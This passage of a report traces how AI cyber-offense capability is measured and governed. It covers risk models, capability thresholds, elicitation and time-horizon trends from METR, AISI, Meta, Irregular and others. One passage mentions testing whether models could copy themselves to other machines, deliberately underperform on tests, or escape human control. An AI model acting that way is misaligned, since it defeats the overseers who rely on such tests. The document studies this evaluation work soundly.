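All these decisions leave open how much harm a given score implies. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate this in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a paper led by SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They object that developers who rely on thresholds alone never measure risk itself and so can't say how much a safeguard reduces it.

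Their models multiply four quantities:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

They first estimate each quantity for a world with little or no AI. Then they ask experts how it would change if attackers had a model with a particular score on Cybench or BountyBench, a set of tasks based on real bug bounties.

An invented example shows how the link works. Suppose an attack has three steps, which succeed 50%, 40% and 50% of the time without AI. The whole attack then succeeds 10% of the time. An expert learns that a model solves 80% of Cybench and guesses that, with its help, the second step would succeed 60% of the time. The attack's chance of success becomes

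0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15%.

The expert would accept anything from 45% to 80% in place of the 60%, so the overall chance could be anywhere from 11% to 20%. If 100 attackers each try twice a year and each success causes $1 million in damage, expected annual damage rises from $20 million to $30 million, though the higher figure could be anywhere from about $23 million to $40 million.

The number of attackers may change as well. If the expert's best guess is that the model would raise it to 200, with a range of 100 to 400, the estimate becomes $60 million and the range stretches from $23 million to $160 million. Most of that spread comes from the number of attackers, which no hacking test measures. (The real models sample thousands of combinations, since all the guesses are unlikely to be at their extremes together.)

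Murray and colleagues found the same pattern when nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one of the study's nine scenarios. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about the chances of success. They also disagreed more about the effects of harder benchmark tasks, which newer models are starting to solve.

In the models, the AI systems of 2025 already appeared to increase risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and published them mainly to show experts where they disagree. Jackson and colleagues recommend a similar approach using Bayesian networks, which link probabilities so that new evidence about one updates the others.

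Saturation is a further problem for these risk models. By late 2025 the best Cybench score was 82%. Once several AI models score near 100%, a risk model based on Cybench would assign them all about the same risk, even if one can break out of a hardened browser and another can't. Switching to harder tests would require new estimates from experts.

### Whether to wait for a series

People disagree about whether acting on a threshold requires a comparable series of results or just one well-documented demonstration. The decisions about Mythos Preview and Astra support the second view. OpenAI's Critical level, for instance, describes things a model can do. A working exploit against a hardened system shows that the model can do at least one of them, so there was no reason to wait for three more models to establish a trend.

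Trends can also point to the wrong date. One of Meta's thresholds covers automatically finding and reliably exploiting weaknesses in popular software that would take expert teams a month or more to find. One person's working month is about 160 hours. AISI's July 2026 estimate of the time horizon was 14 hours. Reaching 160 hours would take 3.5 doublings, or 16 to 17 months at 4.7 months per doubling, so the date would be late 2027. A whole team's month contains more working hours, so it would be reached later still.

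By April 2026, however, Mythos Preview had found a weakness that people had missed for 27 years. This doesn't show that the model met Meta's threshold, because nobody knows how long a team would have taken to find the weakness, and it only let an attacker crash a machine. The two kinds of evidence can diverge this far because AISI's horizon describes tasks that a model solves four times out of five, while Anthropic's search could succeed even if most of its thousand runs failed.

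Developers choose which demonstrations to publish, and a success in one program may not carry over to others. The absence of a demonstration is poor evidence of safety, because the testers may not have tried hard enough. To rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, a developer needs tests that a dangerous model would be expected to pass and a serious effort to elicit the model's capabilities.

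A series is most useful before anyone has a dangerous model to demonstrate. If safeguards take *L* months to build and ability doubles every *d* months, a warning test for a threshold X* should sit no higher than

X* / 2^(*L*/*d*).

For a threshold of eight hours and safeguards that take six months, the warning should come at 4.8 hours if ability doubles every eight months, and at 3.3 hours if it doubles every 4.7 months. If ability doubles every 1.4 months, the most extreme reading of the spring 2026 results, the warning should come at about 25 minutes. A developer without any estimate of the doubling time, *d*, can't tell whether its warning test leaves enough time for safeguards.

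Advance notice matters most for open models, because a demonstration comes too late to restrict access once the weights are published. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Claude Mythos 5 came out in June, so that gap implied an open model of similar ability between October and January. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new ranges. The forecast held even though AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported Moonshot as saying it had deliberately reduced the new model's ability to hack.

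## Who developed repeated testing on fixed tasks

Organizations motivated by AI safety have a strong claim to having developed capability thresholds, a shared claim to having developed the practice of recording elicitation effort, and a weak claim to having developed repeated testing on fixed tasks. Computer scientists have long measured progress by running new systems on old test sets, and Meta, Irregular and university researchers all did this for security tasks. METR's most distinctive contribution was a design, published in March 2024, that combined all three practices.

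### Thresholds in 2023

*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, an early proposal from May 2023, recommended testing models for dangerous capabilities and for any tendency to use them harmfully, and basing company policies and regulation on the results.

On September 19, Anthropic (2023) made commitments that depended on such tests. It defined "AI safety levels", modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials, and promised to pause training if a model's abilities were about to exceed what its safeguards could handle. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* calls this commitment "first-of-its-kind".

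Anthropic's test for autonomous abilities listed five tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours, including breaking into a flawed web service and writing a worm that spreads between almost undefended machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, at up to about $1,000 per try, and crossed the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. A model with a 10% chance of success per try would pass a task 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Anthropic chose this lenient rule because it thought developers could easily make such a model much more reliable.

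Anthropic also scheduled retests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective training compute, which is computing power adjusted for better methods. The policy thus had a threshold, rules for elicitation and a retesting schedule. It did not yet have a fixed set of tasks, because Anthropic called the five tasks placeholders and expected to change them. It also lacked a test for misuse in cyberattacks, but Anthropic planned to develop one with outside experts.

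Anthropic credited the framework to the researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, which later became METR. ARC Evals published its own account a week later. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR asks developers to state which capabilities would make further development unsafe, how they would detect them, and whether they would pause. METR predicted that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months.

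OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on December 18, 2023, linked to the ARC Evals post and defined four risk levels specifically for hacking. A model reached "Medium" if it made attackers much more productive, for example by saving them more than twice the time on key tasks. OpenAI could still release a model that remained at Medium after safeguards, so reaching that level didn't restrict much. But the Medium level did cover AI that greatly helps human attackers without replacing them, which critics later found missing from OpenAI's 2025 definition of "High".

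Two leading developers adopted the approach within three months of each other and both pointed to ARC Evals, which is good evidence that ARC Evals influenced them. Anthropic also cited emerging policy proposals from the UK, the EU and the US, and the idea of levels came from biosafety. Security vendors play little part in this history, as expected of companies that don't train models and so have none to withhold.

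### Recording how hard testers tried

Researchers routinely report how many attempts a model had, but estimating how much higher another team could score with the same model is harder. In its March guidelines, METR (2024) proposed estimating this gap by examining why each attempt failed.

If the agent software accidentally cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds, METR calls the failure "spurious". The tester should fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. If the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept, the failure counts. Some fixes help on one task but hurt on another. For example, a model that checks every step carefully may make fewer mistakes but run out of tokens. Testers can work on such problems using separate practice tasks before the real test.

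The testers then explain every failed run and state that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. METR suggested checking this claim later by asking another team to try. Palisade's work on InterCode nine months later was in effect such a check on earlier teams' scores, and it showed that those teams had left a great deal of the models' ability unused. METR acknowledged that it had not yet done a full evaluation with its own method and called its recommendations reasoned guesses.

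In a companion study, METR (2024) measured the effect of elicitation on 195 tasks, with 500,000 tokens for each. GPT-4 scored 5% before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions. The June 2023 release scored 30% in the same simple scaffold. METR then added better tools and prompts, and had another model choose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. This raised the score to 38%, a gain that could be due to chance.

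METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to further improve the performance of a model that its developer has already trained to act as an agent. This conclusion did not apply well to hacking, where Palisade raised GPT-4o's score from 30% to 92%. Only two of METR's 195 tasks were hacking puzzles. METR's method of calculating success rates at smaller token budgets from the same runs has held up better, and McFadyen and colleagues recommended it in 2026.

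Google's Naptime study, which had appeared by July 2024, was the clearer early measurement for hacking specifically. It measured the effects of better tools and extra attempts separately. METR had published its general method a few months earlier, but people motivated by ordinary security concerns were also finding out how much elicitation matters.

### A fixed scale from METR

METR's evaluation protocol, also from March 2024, had a scoring system meant to survive changes to the set of tasks. METR (2024) sorted tasks into levels by how long they take a human, with each level covering tasks about four times as long as the one before. The tester averages the success rates within each level and adds up the averages to get a total *L*. The time horizon in hours is then

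*H* = 4^*L* / 60.

One of METR's examples has success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the five easiest levels and zero on the rest. These rates add up to an *L* of 3.34, and *H* is about 1.7 hours. Each level counts equally, however many tasks it contains, so a tester can add tasks without changing a model's expected score. XBOW had no such scoring rule when it moved to harder targets.

The protocol required a token budget worth at least twice what a human would cost for the same task. METR also suggested, as a cautious threshold, that a model with a measured horizon under one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe through autonomous action. It wanted developers to consider the rate of increase as well as the current score. The same document included a comparable scale, and it predated METR's published software trend by a year.

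But METR had not tested whether the scale rose smoothly as models improved, and it acknowledged that the time humans take on a task was not a great measure of its difficulty for AI. The tasks covered general computer work, including hacking. Peters, Lyptus Research and AISI later applied METR's approach to hacking specifically.

AISI was already drawing on METR's work in its first published results, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (May 2024). It grouped general software tasks by how long they would take a human, and took all but one of the longest tasks from METR. The hacking tests came from other sources. AISI used 83 puzzles from a Carnegie Mellon contest for high-school students, 12 from a New York University contest and 10 private ones, and for the harder puzzles it recreated tools from an academic study.

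AISI gave each model three attempts per puzzle and described the scaffold, but it stated token limits only for the software tasks. It called the results a "snapshot" and identified the five models by colours rather than names, so someone who later tested a named model could not have compared it with "Purple" or "Green".

The trend came later, in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on two years of tests on more than 30 systems. The average success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks had risen from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. AISI usually ran each task ten times per model, and it used METR's method to estimate how quickly the length of hacking tasks that models could solve was growing. The spread of this method from METR to AISI and Lyptus is the best evidence that safety-motivated evaluators made a distinct contribution, because it produced long series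 of results with documented test conditions.

### Meta's and Irregular's series

Meta published *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), a reusable set of security tests, in December 2023, five months before AISI published any results. It covered seven models. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of such tests, calls CyberSecEval the longest-running cybersecurity suite for language models and notes that each new release added categories without replacing earlier ones.

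However, the first release did not measure hacking ability. In one part, Meta gave models 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks and recorded how often they complied, so a more cautious model would score better even if it was equally able to attack. The other part measured how often models wrote insecure code during ordinary programming tasks. The average was 30% in December 2023. In July 2024, a new group of models averaged 31% on the code-completion part of this test. Because the two averages cover different models and not quite the same tasks, they give little idea of the trend even in this narrower ability.

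Meta added tests of exploitation in April 2024, after AISI had begun its private testing. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) used small, randomly generated programs so that models could not have memorized the answers. It kept the insecure-code tests unchanged. The paper is for people who build or choose language models or want to automate security work.

Three months later, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, reported that Meta's Llama 3 405B beat GPT-4 Turbo by 23% on small exploitation challenges. This repeated a test of hacking ability, but it covered only three months and left out the tools that Naptime had shown to be very important for GPT-4 Turbo. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that their test programs were toy-sized and they had not tried more elaborate agents.

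Meta's team also wrote that they knew of no other work measuring how well different models carry out cyber operations autonomously. AISI had published its comparison of models on hacking puzzles two months earlier, but Meta's team may have considered puzzles a different subject or may not have seen it. Either way, Meta seems to have developed its test independently.

Irregular's series is a more serious rival to AISI's. Since about mid-2024, the company had run a fixed set of private tasks in each of three difficulty tiers. In late 2025, it reported that success rates on the hardest tier had stayed near zero until the middle of that year, then risen to roughly 60% by late autumn. The hardest tasks required expert skills, such as working out an undocumented network protocol or combining several weaknesses into one attack.

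Scores stayed near zero for a year and then rose suddenly, which shows when a group of difficult tasks came within reach. This pattern is less useful for estimating how fast the models themselves improved, because Irregular also used newer scaffolds over time. The company attributed the rise to better reasoning, training data and scaffolds.

The published record therefore looks like this:

| Published | By | Threshold | Elicitation | Fixed tasks |
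|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Yes | Attempts and budget set in advance | Placeholders |
| December 2023 | *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* | No | Single prompts | Yes, but not for hacking ability |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Yes, specific to hacking | Promised tests of enhanced models | Not yet |
| March 2024 | METR | Suggested | Budgets and detailed rules | Yes, mostly general computer work |
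| May 2024 | AISI | No | Partly recorded | Yes, results at one date |
| Late 2025 | Irregular | No | Scaffolds changed | Yes, over 18 months |
| December 2025 | AISI | No | Usually ten runs per task | Yes, over two years |

University researchers and XBOW also contributed to repeated testing on fixed tasks. Cybench's puzzles came with the times of the fastest human teams, so academics also had a human measure of difficulty. Several developers reported scores on the same set. In August 2025, XBOW plotted its agent's success rate with successive models. De Moor and Ziegler described the result as a "steep upward trajectory", so they clearly saw it as a trend.

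### Where Irregular and AISI belong

Irregular is a vendor because it sells security services and publishes tests of AI hacking. It also fits the definition of a safety-motivated evaluator because it tests models to find out whether they could cause serious harm. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* describes the company's mission as protecting the world as AI systems become more capable.

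This testing is a substantial business. Irregular (2025) announced $80 million in investment, led by two venture capital firms, and said its annual revenue had reached millions of dollars. Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and governments among Irregular's clients.

The business exists partly because developers that have promised to act when a model becomes dangerous need tests to detect that, and may want an outside company to run them. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Anthropic used Irregular's scoring framework to assess the cyber risks of Claude 4, and that the UK government uses it too. Anthropic's connection to the company predates Irregular's public launch. Anthropic's 2023 policy drew its security measures from a then-forthcoming report whose contributors included Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs, Irregular's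 former name.

Irregular is good evidence against the claim that companies published only snapshots. It is weaker evidence against the claim that concern about AI safety drove repeated testing, because safety commitments probably created much of the demand. That demand might have existed anyway, since legal liability and their own security give developers ordinary reasons to know whether their products can break into computers.

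Judged by who paid for its work and what they needed to know, Irregular is a commercial evaluator in a market that safety policies helped to create. This test is more informative than calling Irregular safety-motivated simply because it does this work. That would make the historical claim true by definition, because any company that ran a good series of tests would count as safety-motivated.

AISI, a UK government body, tested AI hacking both for security reasons and out of concern that AI could escape human control. It changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes close work with the NCSC and defence science agencies. AISI also tests whether models could copy themselves to other machines or deliberately underperform on tests, which are typical concerns of AI safety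 researchers.

The groups have also borrowed from one another, so it would be hard to divide the credit precisely even with access to everyone's records. AISI's *CyberSecEval 4* adapts Meta's tests to run on Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. A government institute took up METR's methods and ran its study of token budgets with Irregular.

### Reasons to publish, and reasons not to

A company like XBOW tests new models mainly to choose which one to use in its product. A benchmark on which every good model scores 98% doesn't help with that choice, so the company has good reason to replace it. Publishing a detailed test can also help competitors. Tasks that become public may end up in training data, so Irregular keeps its tasks private and shares only overall results.

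Publishing results also helps companies sell products. XBOW had just demonstrated its system at the Black Hat security conference when the system got a much better result with GPT-5, and the company published the comparison the following week. It would have had less reason to write about a new model that made no difference.

This kind of selective publication does less damage to a trend than one might expect, because a trend in the best available score needs only record-setting results, which vendors most want to publish. The damage comes from leaving out periods without progress. Suppose a vendor's score is 40% in January, stays there until November and reaches 70% in December. If the vendor publishes only the first and last scores, readers will infer steady growth of about 2.7 points a month and miss the sudden jump.

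An evaluator that advises on danger has more reason to publish unchanged scores, because they may mean existing safeguards are still adequate. But Irregular reported its long run of near-zero scores only after the scores had risen.

Vendors sometimes release tests for others to use. XBOW published its 104 tasks in 2024. A year later, CrowdStrike, a large security company, and Meta released open tests of defensive work that build on CyberSecEval (CrowdStrike, 2025). Such a release can attract customers and influence how they compare products, but it also lets outsiders build their own series of results.

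Safety-motivated evaluators have biases as well. They need grants, public money or attention, and they are more likely to get these by finding that AI is quickly becoming dangerous than by finding that little has changed. They also tend to judge one another's work. METR's Joel Becker funded Peters partly because colleagues at METR were excited about research that built on their work. Governments want their institutes to look useful, and the UK factsheet calls AISI's work "world-leading".

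The published results show little sign of exaggeration, though. METR reported that its efforts to improve GPT-4 had produced no significant gain. AISI described its eight-month doubling time as an upper bound, and its later estimates were shorter, so if anything its published figures had understated the pace of progress.

Dependence on AI developers could create a bias in the other direction. AISI tests some models before release, which requires the developers' cooperation. It withheld the models' names from its first published results, in May 2024, but named the models in its reports from late that year. AISI said its 2025 trends report was not meant to compare particular models or developers. There may be good reasons for this discretion, but it also spares companies embarrassment. Irregular has a more direct conflict of interest, because the companies whose models it tests are its customers.

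### What would have happened without them

Somebody would probably still have measured a trend in AI hacking without safety-motivated evaluators, because the data are cheap to collect. Peters did the first time-horizon study of hacking as a hobby project, and two small grants paid for most of the Lyptus study. The Manifund grant record lists roughly $10,000 for the professionals who took part, another $10,000 for access to models, and about $50,000 for salaries. A company with Irregular's funding could easily have paid for that.

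Evaluators can run old models on new tasks, so a late start would not have ruined the series either. AISI tested older models for its trends report, which covers models released since 2022 even though AISI began testing only in November 2023. If Peters had started a year later, the estimated growth rate might have been about the same.

The grants probably made the hacking studies happen sooner. Becker thought a lack of money limited Peters to about one and a half days a week on this research, and wanted to raise that to four. Other researchers might have done similar studies, but it isn't obvious that they would have measured difficulty by how long tasks take people, because that meant paying professionals or finding suitable contest records. Without METR's example, researchers would most likely have charted success rates, which can show improvement but don't give a doubling time.

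Some evidence is lost for good if nobody collects it at the time:

- **Retired models.** METR recorded how three versions of GPT-4 performed in one scaffold. By 2025, Peters could no longer get access to GPT-4, so an outsider could not have started that comparison then. OpenAI might still be able to, if it has kept the models.
- **Test conditions.** Nobody outside XBOW can reconstruct the conditions behind its 85% score from 2024.
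- **Access before release.** A test carried out a year late can fill in a point on a chart, but it can't help a developer decide whether to release the model, or give defenders time to prepare.

Losing early access matters most for policy. An evaluator who starts a year late may recover the whole curve, but too late for its early part to be useful as a warning.

Without METR or AISI, Irregular, XBOW and OpenAI would probably still have tested successive models, since they all had commercial or internal reasons to do so. Only some of their results would have become public, as in 2025, mostly when the company had something to announce and often without the budget or scaffold details needed to compare them.

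Safety-motivated evaluators did not always do better. AISI began testing in November 2023 and published its first long series two years later, at almost the same time as Irregular. Until then, AISI had mainly published separate results, such as the May 2024 snapshot of five unnamed models and the reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that it wrote with its US counterpart late that year. METR, Peters and Lyptus have a better claim to making the measurements public, because they published a method that others could apply.

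Without ARC Evals, thresholds would probably have come later or been vaguer. Governments were already asking for tests of cyber risk, and Wan and colleagues cited the White House's voluntary commitments and concerns from the NCSC as reasons for Meta's own work. But a promise to test a model doesn't commit a developer to act on the result. ARC Evals linked test results to commitments to act, and Anthropic and OpenAI adopted this approach before either had a model that could carry out serious attacks by itself. When OpenAI's hacking scores rose sharply in late 2025, it already had a "High" level to prepare for, and it began planning as though each new model would reach it.
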